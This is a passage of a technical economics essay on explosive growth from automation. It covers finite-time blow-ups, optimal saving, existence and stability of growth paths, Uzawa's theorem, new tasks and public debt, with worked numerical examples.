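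The second substitute is a finite horizon. If households in the 20% example plan to use up all their capital by a fixed date, a best plan exists for any θ. The table gives their initial consumption as a yearly share of capital.

| Horizon | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| 20 years | 12.4% | 0.68% |
| 50 years | 11.0% | 0.0054% |
| 100 years | 11.0% | 0.0000018% |

With θ = 2, the horizon hardly matters once it is longer than a few decades, and the plan approaches the 11% that is optimal with an infinite horizon. Groth describes a similar result, known as the turnpike property, for economies with a steady state. If the horizon is long, the best path stays close to the steady state for most of that time, just as a driver on a long trip makes a detour to use the motorway.

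With θ = 0.5, each extension of the horizon makes the household consume less today, and in the limit it again consumes nothing. *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems* (2008) identifies a condition under which the limit of finite-horizon plans is also optimal for an infinite horizon under the overtaking criterion. An economist who solves an explosive model over 50 or 100 years should therefore check that a longer horizon gives the same results for the early years.

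### Existence theorems and the dates after the blow-up

A blow-up also makes it harder to prove that a best plan exists. Such proofs usually rely on the fact that a continuous function has a maximum on a closed and bounded set, so they need some limit on what the economy can produce at each date. Over an infinite horizon, that limit must also grow slowly enough for discounted utility to add up to a finite number.

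Romer's theorem gives an example of such a limit. In his model, knowledge has increasing returns in production, so the growth rate of output can keep rising. But research has strongly diminishing returns at any given moment, which caps the growth rate of knowledge. If 1% more knowledge yields p% more output, an optimum exists when p times this cap is less than the rate of impatience. With p = 1.5 and impatience of 2% a year, the cap must be below 1.33% a year. Output growth can then rise forever but stays below 2%.

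The condition is sufficient for any concave utility function, so it is stricter than necessary when θ is above one. Romer works through an example with θ = 0, in which households don't mind when they consume. An equilibrium still exists in this case, and growth rises steadily towards its ceiling.

Romer also had to prove that a competitive equilibrium exists, because increasing returns rule out the usual method. Each firm takes the whole economy's knowledge as given, so it doesn't face increasing returns itself, and its problem has a solution. An equilibrium is a path of knowledge that firms and households reproduce when they expect it. This part of the argument could apply to an economy with a blow-up, but the ceiling on growth can't, because growth rates near the blow-up date T exceed any ceiling. Romer's theorem therefore doesn't apply to such an economy, which may or may not have an equilibrium.

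The Ramsey model's infinite horizon is also a problem. Households add up utility over all future dates, but a blow-up model's equations don't define capital, output or consumption from the blow-up date T onward. An economist has to decide how to treat those dates.

One option is to assume that consumption is infinite from T onwards. If θ is above one, utility after T is zero, its upper limit, and total utility can still be finite. If θ is one or less, utility after T is infinite for every path that reaches infinite consumption, so a household would have no reason to prefer a blow-up in 100 years to one in 1,000 years, or to care what it consumes in the meantime.

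The other option is to end the horizon at T. Utility before T then matters again, and each household takes T and the path of returns as given because it is too small to influence the date. The disadvantage is that wealth held at T has no value in itself, though people would presumably want to go on living in a very rich economy.

### The worked case with households that choose

Ending the horizon at T makes it possible to check whether households would choose to save enough for a blow-up. The calculation below, which does not come from a published paper, adds the consumption rule to the earlier economy with α = β = φ = 1/2 and σ = 1, in which output grows like (T − t)^(−7) and capital like (T − t)^(−6). It assumes that ideas are a free by-product of the capital stock, so owners of capital earn only capital's half of output.

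1. Capital grows at the rate 6/(T − t). Close to T, depreciation is negligible next to investment, so sY/K is also 6/(T − t).
2. The return on capital is half of Y/K, which is 3/(s(T − t)). Depreciation lowers it by a constant that no longer matters near T.
3. By the consumption rule, consumption grows at 3/(θs(T − t)), since impatience is negligible too.
4. If the saving rate settles at a constant, consumption must grow as fast as output, at 7/(T − t).

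Equating the last two growth rates gives

s = 3/(7θ).

With θ = 2, households save 21% of output near the blow-up. Seventy years before the blow-up, output grows by about 10% a year and the return is about 20%. Seven years before it, the figures are 100% and 200%.

A saving rate below one requires θ above 3/7, but finite total utility requires θ above 6/7. Utility at each moment involves c^(1−θ), which scales as (T − t)^(−7(1−θ)), so the total up to T is finite only if 7(1 − θ) is less than one. The terminal condition also requires θ above 6/7, because the value of remaining wealth, measured in utility, is K·c^(−θ). This scales as (T − t)^(7θ−6), which goes to zero only if the exponent is positive.

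| θ | Saving rate near T | Utility up to T | Terminal condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | finite | holds |
| 1 | 43% | finite | holds |
| 6/7 | 50% | infinite | fails |
| 0.7 | 61% | infinite | fails |
| 0.4 | 107%, impossible | – | – |

The cut-off is 50% because capital earns half of output, so households that save less than this invest only part of their capital income. If they save more, they also invest part of their wages, and the discounted value of all wages earned before T is infinite. A household could then borrow against those wages to pay for any amount of consumption, so no plan would be best.

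Other parameter values give a similar result. If capital grows like (T − t)^(−p), output grows like (T − t)^(−(p+1)), and θ must exceed a cut-off of p/(p + 1). With σ = 0.6 instead of 1, loop strength γ falls from 2 to 1.2, p rises to 22 and the cut-off rises to 0.96. As γ falls towards one, the cut-off rises towards one but never reaches it. Households with θ of one or more therefore always pass this test, and economists usually choose values in that range.

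A finite-time blow-up is in one respect easier to reconcile with household choice than growth that rises forever without blowing up. In the AK model with ever-rising productivity, any θ below one eventually rules out a best plan. In the worked case of a blow-up, a best plan exists for θ as low as 0.86, because utility has only a limited time to accumulate. This advantage disappears if the household also counts the infinite consumption after the blow-up date T.

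### Data as a by-product of production

Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia prove a result of this kind for a complete model in *Data-Driven Automation*, dated June 2026. In their model, machines need data to perform a task, and doing the task generates that data. A law firm's past cases, for example, can help train a system that does legal work. Data does not wear out, and a unit of capital produces D^ν units of a task, where D is the accumulated data on that task and ν is between zero and one. More data therefore always raises output, but with diminishing returns.

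The analysis begins with a fixed stock of capital. If the elasticity of substitution e is below 1/ν, machines eventually take over almost every task, and wages rise at first and then level off. People keep doing the tasks for which data is scarce, which produces the data that machines lack. If e is above 1/ν and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, capital concentrates in the tasks that already have the most data. People then keep a share of the tasks permanently, and wages grow without limit. However, if data from every task is useful for every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, almost every task is eventually automated, whatever the value of e.

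Without new capital, this automation is slow in the long run. The share of tasks left to people falls in proportion to t^(−ν/(1−ν)), where t is the time since the start. With ν = 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, the exponent is −1/4, so the share halves only when t grows sixteenfold. Explosive growth therefore depends on investment, which depends on household saving.

For the model with saving, Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that all tasks are alike and that data on one task is of no use for another. These assumptions simplify the model greatly. If a worker produces one unit of any task, total output is

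Y = L + D^ν·K,

and data grows by the amount of output, Ḋ = Y. The elasticity e has dropped out. Firms keep shifting identical tasks from people to machines until both cost the same, so capital and labour act as perfect substitutes in the whole economy even if the tasks themselves are complements. Wages stay constant. Capital earns D^ν, which rises without limit even if people do most of the work, because their output generates data too.

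The proof has two parts. The first shows that output becomes infinite at a finite date if the saving rate stays above some positive floor from some date onwards. Capital then eventually grows at least in proportion to data, so data grows at least as fast as in the one-variable model with h = ν. With ν = 0.2 and data growing by 10% a year on such a path, output becomes infinite in about 50 years. The floor is necessary because if households saved nothing, capital would wear out and output would fall back to L, however much data the economy had collected.

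The second part derives the saving rate by guessing that it settles at a positive constant s and then checking the guess. Capital grows by sY and data by Y, so the ratio of capital to data approaches s. Output then grows at (1 + ν)s·D^ν, while consumption grows at D^ν/θ. The two rates are equal if

s = 1/((1 + ν)θ).

With ν = 0.2, this saving rate is 42% for θ = 2 and 83% for θ = 1. It is higher than in the worked case because nearly all income here eventually goes to capital. Since the rate is positive, the floor exists and the first part of the proof applies.

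Calling this path an equilibrium requires a definition of an optimal plan that allows for a blow-up. Farboodi, Koh and Xia count a feasible plan as optimal if it gives infinite discounted utility, or if it satisfies both the consumption rule and the transversality condition. They use the first test when θ is one or less and the second when θ is above one.

The first test is much weaker than it looks. A saving rate below 100% requires θ to be above 1/(1 + ν), or 0.83 when ν is 0.2. At any θ above that threshold, utility up to the blow-up is finite, by the same calculation as in the worked case. For θ between 0.83 and 1, the infinite utility must therefore come entirely from dates after the blow-up, which the equations do not define. The result still holds in this range if the horizon ends at T, because the path also meets the terminal condition there.

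For θ below 0.83, the formula gives a saving rate above 100%, so the guess fails. A path with a fixed saving rate of 50% would still explode, and its utility would already be infinite before T, so it is optimal by the definition. But a path with a saving rate of 20% would be optimal too, so we can't use the definition to predict what such households would do.

The result is more secure for θ above one, where it establishes that fast growth is compatible with households' choices near the blow-up date, even when data has steeply diminishing returns. The proof doesn't trace the path back to an arbitrary starting stock of capital and data, and it leaves open whether there are other equilibria. Farboodi, Koh and Xia think the assumption of identical tasks matters little for the explosion, but the proof covers only that case.

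### Computing a path without a steady state

Most growth models are too complicated to solve by hand, and standard numerical methods need a steady state. Some approximate the equations close to the steady state. Others compute a transition between two steady states, such as the economy before automation and the economy long after it, by searching for the starting level of consumption that leads to the second. An explosive model has no second steady state, so this search can't identify the correct starting level.

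Many paths satisfy the equations that hold at each date, so solving the model also requires a condition at the end of the horizon. *Solving Models of Economic Dynamics with Ridgeless Kernel Regressions* (2024) notes that a dynamic model needs transversality conditions to be well posed.

An economist can restore a steady state by adding an input in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose machines and land produce everything, land earns 5% of income, and productivity rises by 1% a year. Growth then settles at 1%/(1 − 0.95), or 20% a year, and standard methods work again. But because growth is now constant, economists can't use this model to study how households would behave during explosive growth.

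Another solution is to use a long finite horizon. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) does this in a model of the economy and the climate. A neural network takes the calendar date as one of its inputs and learns the decisions of a planner who acts for the whole economy. The simulated paths start from the state of the world in 2015 and run for 300 years. With impatience of 1.5% a year, the discount factor after 300 years is about 0.011, so the state of the economy then has little influence on decisions today.

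This reasoning requires discounting to outweigh growth. In the AK example with θ = 0.5, if a household's consumption grows by 10% a year, its discounted utility rises by 3% a year. After 300 years, discounted utility is about 8,000 times its starting level, so the final years of the horizon largely determine the solution. With a blow-up, the horizon must also end before T. On the worked path, an economy growing at 3% a year is only 233 years from T.

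Rescaling the variables can provide a target for numerical solution even when the economy blows up. In the worked case, output and capital become infinite, but the saving rate settles at 3/(7θ), and the growth rate of ideas settles at two thirds of the growth rate of capital. Neither value depends on the blow-up date T, so the path can be computed without knowing T in advance. Approximating the equations near these two values shows that the rescaled system behaves as it would near an ordinary saddle point. For given stocks of capital and ideas close to the explosive path, only one starting level of consumption leads to the two values. Romer's existence proof similarly traps the equilibrium path between two curves that never meet, which Romer compares to a saddle point that has moved infinitely far away.

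Finding such a target requires knowing how fast each variable grows near the blow-up. Jones's recipe is to guess that every variable is a power of T − t and match the exponents. This works when the automated shares and the other parameters are constant. If machines are still taking over tasks, the exponents keep changing, and a target based on today's values could be badly wrong.

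## Whether the economy returns to its growth path

Wars, financial crises and unexpected changes in technology keep pushing economies off their growth paths. A path is locally stable if the economy returns to it after a small push, and globally stable if the economy approaches it from every starting point. A path can be locally but not globally stable, so the starting point can matter. *A note on Keen's model* (2013) simulates an economy that approaches steady growth when continued from one moment but collapses when continued from another.

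### Slopes and eigenvalues

With a single stock, the local test depends only on the sign of one slope. In the earlier Solow economy, capital per worker, k, changes by 0.2·k^(1/3) − 0.05k a year. This change is zero at k = 8, where its slope is −0.033, so small gaps between k and 8 close at 3.3% a year. If the slope were positive, the gaps would grow.

Many simulations calculate each year's capital from the previous year's. At the rest point, the slope of that rule is 0.967 (1 − 0.033), so the rest point is stable because the slope lies between −1 and 1. In the Solow economy, capital also grows at every positive level below eight and shrinks at every level above it, so it converges to eight from any positive starting level.

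When a model has several variables, economists collect the slopes in a matrix called the Jacobian, which shows how the change in each variable depends on the level of every variable. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which particular combinations of deviations from the rest point grow or shrink. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the economy returns to the rest point. If some are positive and some negative, the rest point is a saddle, and the economy reaches it only from special starting positions.

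The Ramsey model, in which households choose how much to save, has a saddle. Patsuk and Berry (2026), in *Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans and a Central Bank*, write out its matrix, which covers capital and consumption. With a constant population, the eigenvalues λ solve

λ² − ρλ − c·|f″(k)|/θ = 0,

where |f″(k)| measures how quickly the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. The product of the two solutions is negative, so they always have opposite signs. In the economy with eight units of capital, impatience of 3⅓% and θ = 2, they are −6.0% and +9.3%.

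Suppose a disaster destroys one of the eight units of capital. To stay on the saddle path, households must immediately cut consumption from 1.60 to about 1.51. The capital shortfall then shrinks by 6% a year. If households choose a slightly different level of consumption, the error grows by 9.3% a year, doubling every seven and a half years.

Patsuk and Berry object that no real household could find such a narrow path. The usual defence is that the transversality condition rules out all the other paths, but applying it requires perfect foresight. They cite a laboratory experiment by Vivian Lei and Charles Noussair in which market institutions helped people converge to the best steady state. They also cite Mordecai Kurz, who showed in 1968 that an error in the initial prices grows unless something corrects it. They propose that a central bank add capital to the economy or withdraw it, which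 under certain conditions makes the rest point stable from any nearby start, without foresight. Their objection applies to households that never revise their plans. Households that recalculated every few years would correct most of an error before it doubled.

A unique saddle path also requires as many negative eigenvalues as there are variables that can't jump. The Ramsey model needs exactly one, because capital can't jump but consumption can. With none, households could not reach the rest point, and with two, many starting levels of consumption would lead there. *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (2025) studies a system of four variables and can't determine the signs of the eigenvalues algebraically. It relies on numerical examples, in which at least one eigenvalue is negative, and concludes that the equilibrium is unique and saddle-path stable. But only one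 of its variables, the ratio of physical to human capital, can't jump, so finding at least one negative eigenvalue doesn't establish uniqueness, which requires exactly one.

Frank Hahn found in 1966 that an economy with two capital goods may fail to approach balanced growth from a wide range of starting points, even if everyone's expectations are correct. An automated economy has several capital goods, such as robots, chips and data centres, so it may not converge to balanced growth as the one-good models do.

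### A steady state that disappears

Automation can also remove the position to which the economy used to return. Suppose machines can do everything workers do, and a worker produces one unit of output while a machine produces A. Total output is AK + L, and with a fixed saving rate capital changes by

K̇ = s(AK + L) − δK = (sA − δ)K + sL.

The slope is sA − δ at every level of capital. If it is negative, capital settles at sL/(δ − sA). If it is positive, no steady state exists, and the growth rate approaches sA − δ. The table uses s = 0.25 and δ = 0.05.

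| Output per machine (A) | Slope | Steady-state capital | Time to close half of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.025 | 10L | 28 years |
| 0.15 | −0.0125 | 20L | 55 years |
| 0.19 | −0.0025 | 100L | 277 years |
| 0.20 | 0 | none; capital rises by 0.25L a year | – |
| 0.30 | +0.025 | none; growth approaches 2.5% | – |

As machines improve, the steady state moves further away and the economy takes longer to recover from shocks. At A = 0.2 the steady state is at infinity. Patsuk and Berry recall that Solow noted in 1956 that capital per worker could rise without limit in a very productive economy.

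Growth does not have to accelerate after the steady state disappears. If A jumps from 0.1 to 0.3 while the economy is at rest with 10L of capital, capital starts growing at 5% a year, and its growth then slows towards 2.5%. This growth rate is stable, but the starting level of capital has a permanent effect. An economy that starts with 20L of capital instead of 10L also ends up growing at 2.5%, with about 50% more capital. After a war or a crash, such an economy would return to its old growth rate, but its capital would stay below its old path.

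Edhan and Hellman's model with artificial labour has a related threshold, "automation breakaway", at which saving out of the income from capital and artificial labour can pay for continued automation without any saving by workers. In the example above, at A = 0.1 and K = 10L, machine income is 1L, of which the owners save 0.25L. Depreciation is 0.5L, so workers' saving has to cover the other 0.25L. At A = 0.3, the owners save 0.75L, which more than covers depreciation.

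Edhan and Hellman also ask whether breakaway lasts. Each further step of automation raises the investment needed to continue, and the extra saving from non-labour income must cover the increase. That saving can be enough even if the step lowers total output, because the step moves income from workers to owners of machines. But the same shift can undermine automation before breakaway, when the economy still depends on workers' saving.

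The steady state at A = 0.1 exists only because the saving rate is fixed, so households cannot respond to the return on machines. At a net return of 5%, households with impatience of 2% and θ = 2 would want their consumption to grow by 1.5% a year. If they could choose how much to save, they would accumulate more than 10L of capital and eventually save 65% of output to sustain that growth.

### New tasks as a restoring force

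If machines keep taking over tasks and people never acquire new ones, the human share of tasks can only fall. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) adds new tasks in which workers have an advantage. Each new task replaces an old one, so the total stays the same, and the human share changes by the difference between the rate of creation and the rate of automation.

A balanced growth path requires new tasks to add to the human share of tasks as fast as automation reduces it. If both rates were fixed, this would be a knife-edge condition. For example, if people do 60% of tasks, and each year new tasks add 2 percentage points to that share while automation removes 2.5, the share reaches zero after 120 years.

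In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, profits determine the rates of automation and new task creation. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it become available for other work, and labour becomes cheaper relative to capital. Firms then gain less from automating the next task and more from inventing tasks that use labour. Suppose, for illustration, that this response closes 5% of the gap between the human share of tasks and its long-run level each year. If a burst of automation cuts the share from its long-run level of 60% to 50%, new tasks outpace automation by half a percentage point in the first year, and the share recovers to about 55% after 14 years.

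The restoring force may fail because the capital stock also responds to automation. Suppose, in the simple task model with e = 1 and workers equally good at every task, that machines doing every task would yield 0.15 units of output a year per unit of capital. Suppose also that households accept a rental price of 0.10, which covers 5% depreciation and 5% impatience. When machines do half of all tasks, the long-run wage is 2.25 times the rental price. If machines take over another tenth of all tasks while the capital stock stays the same, this ratio falls to 1.5, as the restoring force requires. But automation also raises the return on capital, so households build more machines until the rental price returns to 0.10. The ratio then rises to 2.76, and the incentive to automate is stronger than it was at the start.

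In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers' advantage in new tasks can offset this effect unless the long-run rental price of capital is too low relative to the wage, in which case the economy automates every task. Otherwise the economy has a stable balanced growth path on which automation and new tasks advance together. The long-run rental price is the sum of depreciation, impatience and θ times the growth rate, so patient households make full automation more likely. The rates of automation and task creation also depend on how productive scientists are at each kind of research, and for some values of these productivities the model has several balanced growth paths.

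The theorem shows that a restoring force can exist, but its strength in practice is an empirical question. In a brief for general readers, also from 2018, Acemoglu and Restrepo write that new tasks need not appear as fast as automation proceeds, and that the force is not guaranteed to be strong enough. AI could weaken it directly if machines can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, because workers would then have no period of advantage and cheap labour would give firms little reason to create tasks for people.

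The restoring force also requires wages that can fall. In Jacobo (2022), *Back to the Surplus*, workers and firms bargain over pay, and the outcome depends on unemployment benefits and other institutions. If institutions keep labour expensive, firms automate more. Jacobo finds a balanced growth path with automation, new tasks and unemployment, but only for certain combinations of technology and institutions. With other combinations, profits are too low for the economy to replace its capital.

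A restoring force can even lead to full automation. In *Data-Driven Automation*, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms send more capital to the tasks with the least data, so those tasks catch up. This keeps the balance of data between tasks stable and helps machines take over almost every task, and the human share disappears.

### Uzawa's theorem

Hirofumi Uzawa's 1961 theorem gives another reason why balanced growth is fragile. It concerns economies in which doubling capital and labour doubles output. For simplicity, assume the workforce is constant. Suppose that output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates from some date on.

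The first part of the theorem is that output, consumption and capital must grow at the same rate. Output is the sum of consumption, new capital and depreciation, so Y = C + (g + δ)K, where g is the growth rate of capital. If consumption and capital grew at different constant rates, output could not grow at a constant rate.

The second part concerns technology. Let F be the production function at date 0. After t years, output and capital are both e^(gt) times as large, so

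Y(t) = e^(gt)·F(K(t)·e^(−gt), L) = F(K(t), e^(gt)·L).

The last step uses the assumption that doubling both inputs doubles output. Technical progress along the path must therefore be equivalent to an increase in the number of workers.

Better machines generally break this condition. Suppose that machines become 1% more productive each year, on top of progress that acts like extra labour, and that the ratio of capital to output stays constant. If the elasticity of substitution e is 0.5, capital's share of income halves every 70 years. If e = 2, the share grows by 0.5% of its value each year, so a share of one third would reach 100% after 220 years. The share stays constant only if e = 1, because a 1% improvement in machines then has the same effect as a certain percentage increase in workers. Balanced growth therefore requires either that machines never improve in this sense or that e is exactly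 1.

American data seem to conflict with this. Growth was fairly steady for most of the twentieth century, even though most estimates of e are below one and machines have become much cheaper relative to consumer goods, which suggests that they have been improving. Gregory Casey and Ryo Horii showed in 2024 that a weaker but still exact condition applies when production uses a third input. Balanced growth can then continue as machines improve if the elasticity between capital and one input other than labour is exactly one.

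Automation offers a different explanation. When e is below one, better machines lower capital's share and the transfer of tasks to machines raises it, so the two effects can cancel and leave the share unchanged. Jones and Tonetti's accounting for the United States contains both effects. But for them to cancel exactly is another knife-edge condition, unless some mechanism links the speeds of the two processes, as profits do in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

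If machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy satisfies Uzawa's condition only in the long run. When e is below one, the shrinking share of tasks done by humans acts like a growing workforce. Automation also spreads capital over more tasks, which makes each machine less effective, but this effect fades once machines do almost all tasks.

### Balanced growth with ideas, and cycles

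Whether balanced growth is stable in a model with research depends on loop strength. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, study an economy in which a fixed share of saving pays for research, existing ideas help or hinder new ones, and old ideas become obsolete. Their model has a unique balanced growth path, driven by population growth. If the workforce grows at n and doubling all inputs other than ideas doubles output and research, the growth rate of ideas in the present notation is approximately

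n/((1 − φ)(1 − γ)).

With n = 1% and φ = 0.5, ideas grow on the balanced path at 2% a year when loop strength γ is zero, 4% when γ is 0.5 and 20% when γ is 0.9. When γ is above one, the formula gives a negative rate, so ideas would have to shrink on that path while the population grew.

Le Van and colleagues prove that the balanced path is globally stable if returns diminish strongly enough and a larger stock of ideas does not reduce the flow of new ones. The second condition includes the effect of more ideas raising output, which funds more research, so the economy can remain stable even if ideas get harder to find at a given level of spending.

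If new ideas become very much harder to find, the economy can overshoot. Take a simplified version with constant inputs to research, in which a fraction d of ideas becomes obsolete each period. Choosing units in which the steady state is 1,

A(next period) = (1 − d)·A + d·A^φ.

The slope at the steady state is 1 − d(1 − φ), and the steady state is unstable if the slope is below −1. With d = 0.8 and φ = −2, the slope is −1.4. If the stock of ideas starts 10% above the steady state, discoveries become so rare that the stock is 12% below it one period later. Discoveries then become easy, and the stock is 21% above the steady state the next period. The swings grow until the stock alternates between about 0.61 and 2.27.

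Such cycles need extreme parameter values. With φ = −2, as in Jones and Tonetti's calibration, more than two thirds of all ideas must become obsolete each period. If 10% become obsolete each period, φ must be below −19. Le Van and colleagues describe the values they use to produce complex dynamics as a stress test, not a calibration. The cycles also depend on research reacting with a one-period delay. With shorter periods, fewer ideas become obsolete in each, and in continuous time this simplified model has no cycles at any value of φ.

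### What stability means for an explosive path

The usual stability tests require a rest point, or at least a path that continues forever. An economy whose output becomes infinite at a finite date has neither. *Financial bubbles* (2014) criticizes economists for automatically discarding models with a finite-time singularity because they want a solution to exist at every date. A path that ends in a singularity can still be stable in one respect and unstable in another.

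In the one-variable model with h = 1, the growth rate is proportional to x. An economy that starts with 3% growth blows up after 33.3 years, and one that starts 1% larger blows up four months earlier. The second economy is 11% larger than the first after 30 years, 33% larger after 32 years, and about a hundred times as large after 33 years. The path is unstable by the ordinary definition, because a small initial difference grows without limit.

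But the two economies are identical when each is the same length of time from its own blow-up date. The shock changes the date but not the shape of the path. A forecaster could therefore be right about how an explosion unfolds and still be badly wrong about the level of output in a given year.

With two stocks, the economy returns to its growth path only if the ratio of the stocks' growth rates is stable. In the worked case with α = β = φ = 1/2 and σ = 1, capital grows 1.5 times as fast as ideas near the blow-up. Let z be the growth rate of capital divided by that of ideas. Ignoring depreciation, the equations imply that a 1% increase in ideas changes z by about 0.01z(1.5 − z). This expression is zero at z = 1.5 and has a negative slope there, so z returns to 1.5 after a small disturbance. If capital and ideas start out growing at the same rate, z reaches 1.27 when ideas have doubled and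 1.48 when they have grown tenfold.

This convergence depends on how much ideas have grown, and may take many years. An economy whose ideas grow by 1% a year takes about 70 years to double them. It could therefore cover most of the path before the exponents 4, 6 and 7 describe it well. The test also assumes a constant saving rate.

Real processes also leave an explosive path before it reaches infinity. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* compares this to a coin spinning on a table, which in theory completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time but in practice is stopped by friction. World population growth peaked around 1970, roughly 80 years before the paper's estimated blow-up date, a gap the paper notes is only 4% of the period covered by the data. But most of the growth on an explosive path comes in the last few percent of the time, so a model that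 fails 80 years early is wrong about nearly all of the explosion.

### Thresholds between decline and explosion

When a stock decays, an economy with increasing returns may need a minimum size to grow. Add decay of 5% a year to the one-variable model:

dx/dt = x² − 0.05x.

The growth rate of x is x − 0.05, so dx/dt = x(x − 0.05), which has rest points at x = 0 and x = 0.05. The slope of the right-hand side is 2x − 0.05, which is −0.05 at the first point and +0.05 at the second. Zero is therefore locally stable, while 0.05 is a threshold, and an economy that starts slightly above or below it moves further away. If x starts at x₀ > 0.05, it blows up after 20·ln(x₀/(x₀ − 0.05)) years.

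| Starting x | Growth rate at the start | Outcome | Blow-up without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −1% | shrinks towards zero | after 25 years |
| 0.05 | 0% | stays at 0.05 | after 20 years |
| 0.051 | 0.1% | blow-up after 79 years | after 20 years |
| 0.06 | 1% | blow-up after 36 years | after 17 years |
| 0.10 | 5% | blow-up after 14 years | after 10 years |

An early shock can therefore turn explosive growth into decline. At x = 0.06, losing a fifth of the stock lowers x to 0.048, and the economy declines. After 20 years of growth, x has reached 0.091, and only a loss of more than 45% would cause a decline.

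The model with capital and ideas has a similar threshold if ideas decay too. (Without decay of ideas, and with α below one, it blows up from any positive start when γ is above one.) With a constant workforce and decay rates δ for capital and d for ideas, there is one steady state with positive stocks. In the variables k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ) from the earlier proof, the product of its two eigenvalues is

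(1 − α)(1 − φ)·δ·d·(1 − γ).

If γ is below one, the product is positive and both eigenvalues are negative, so the steady state is stable. If γ is above one, the eigenvalues have opposite signs and the steady state is a saddle. The saddle path then separates economies that decline from those that grow explosively. An economy can't jump onto this path, because both variables are stocks and can't change instantly. In the worked case, where γ is 2, decay of 5% for both stocks gives eigenvalues of about +1.0% and −6.0%. An economy slightly above the threshold would take about 67 years to double its distance from the threshold, and would appear to be stagnating for most of that time.

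This threshold is unlikely to matter for a growing economy. In the model with γ above one, capital and ideas can both grow only if both are above their steady-state values, and from there each keeps the other growing. An economy in which both are rising has therefore already passed the threshold, as long as the parameters and the workforce stay constant. A catastrophe that destroyed much of the capital stock, or a fall in the number of researchers, could still put the economy back below the threshold.

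An explosion could also undermine itself. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product over many millennia. Roodman's models imply infinite output, but when natural resources respond to economic activity, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into an implosion. In an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman concludes that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is "inherently unstable". That is true of the level of output, but the worked case shows that the shape of the path can be stable. Whether an implosion follows depends on how quickly growth uses up resources and whether technology can replace them. Either question is hard to settle from data on past output alone.

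### A stable economy with exploding public debt

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests stability in a much more detailed model, with a government, foreign owners and 2,000 households that differ in wealth and returns. Over 600 periods, the share of tasks that machines do rises from 50% to about 95%. Wossnig reduces the model to a rule that gives next period's capital from this period's, and calculates the rule's slope at its rest point for five tax and ownership regimes and four levels of automation.

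All the slopes lie between about 0.89 and 0.98, so the capital stock is locally stable in every case. Half of a gap from the growth path closes in six periods at a slope of 0.89 and in 34 periods at 0.98. In the simulations, the ratio of capital to output also settles at the same value whatever the initial capital stock. For comparison, the economy with output AK + L has a yearly slope of 0.975 at A = 0.1 and 1.025 at A = 0.3.

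This stability comes largely from the model's assumptions. Wossnig sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.6, people always keep some tasks, and the model has no research sector that turns capital into ideas. Output therefore has a ceiling, although automation raises it more than 300-fold. Households also consume 85% of their labour income but only 35% of their capital income, so when capital is scarce, its owners earn more, save most of the gain and rebuild the stock. In an earlier version of the model with a different investment rule, output diverged. Wossnig presents the results as conditional on these choices, so they are not evidence against explosive growth in an economy with automated research.

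Public debt behaves differently because interest multiplies any existing balance by 1.02 each period, which is outside the stable range. If the government runs a deficit of 1% of output before interest and output is constant, its debt reaches about three times output after 100 periods and 26 times after 200. In the simulation, governments that pay a universal basic income out of a 15% income tax end up with debts of about 420 times output per person, while those that tax income at 30% remain solvent.

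Capital converges even in the regimes with exploding debt, partly because the interest rate in the model stays at 2% however much the government owes. Real lenders would demand higher rates long before debt grew that large, and heavy government borrowing could divert saving from investment.

Faster growth would make the debt easier to sustain if interest rates stayed low. With output growing by 5% per period and interest still at 2%, the same 1% deficit would stabilize debt at about 35% of output. But when households choose their saving, the transversality condition requires the return on capital to exceed the growth rate. If the government had to pay that return on its debt, the debt would still grow faster than output, and the government would eventually need a surplus before interest to stop debt from rising relative to output.

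## How saving can produce fast growth, stagnation or several equilibria

Government borrowing matters to an automated economy because it draws on the same saving that pays for machines. Building a robot uses resources that people could have consumed. Automation also changes who is able to save, because it moves income from workers to the owners of machines. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) argue that new technologies increase inequality partly by raising capital income.

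A technical note by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving uses the AK model's growth rate, sq − δ, where s is the saving rate, q is yearly output per unit of machine capital, and δ is the depreciation rate. If two dollars of machines produce one dollar of output a year (q = 0.5) and depreciation is 5%, a saving rate of 20% gives growth of 5%, and 40% gives 15%. Doubling the saving rate triples growth in this example because depreciation subtracts the same 5 percentage points in both cases.

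### The same technology with 11.7% and 2.2% growth

*Saving for the Machines* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) simulates one path of automation under two assumptions about saving. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), annual growth reaches 11.7% when households choose their saving optimally, but only 2.2% when saving stays at 23%, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025. Optimal saving rises mainly because automation raises capital's share of income, and the extra capital accounts for much of the difference in growth.

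The formula sq − δ suggests that households would have to raise their saving rate from 23% to 53% for growth to rise from 2.2% to 11.7%. This calculation assumes depreciation of 5% and holds q at about 0.31, the value implied by 2.2% growth at the lower saving rate. The estimate is rough because capital's share changes over time in the full model.

The model's ten-year real yield, the inflation-adjusted annual return on a ten-year loan, also jumps from 5.1% to 13.6% when the automation shock occurs. Under the consumption rule, g = (r − ρ)/θ, an 8.5-percentage-point increase in r raises savers' planned consumption growth by 8.5 points if θ is 1 and by 4.25 points if θ is 2.

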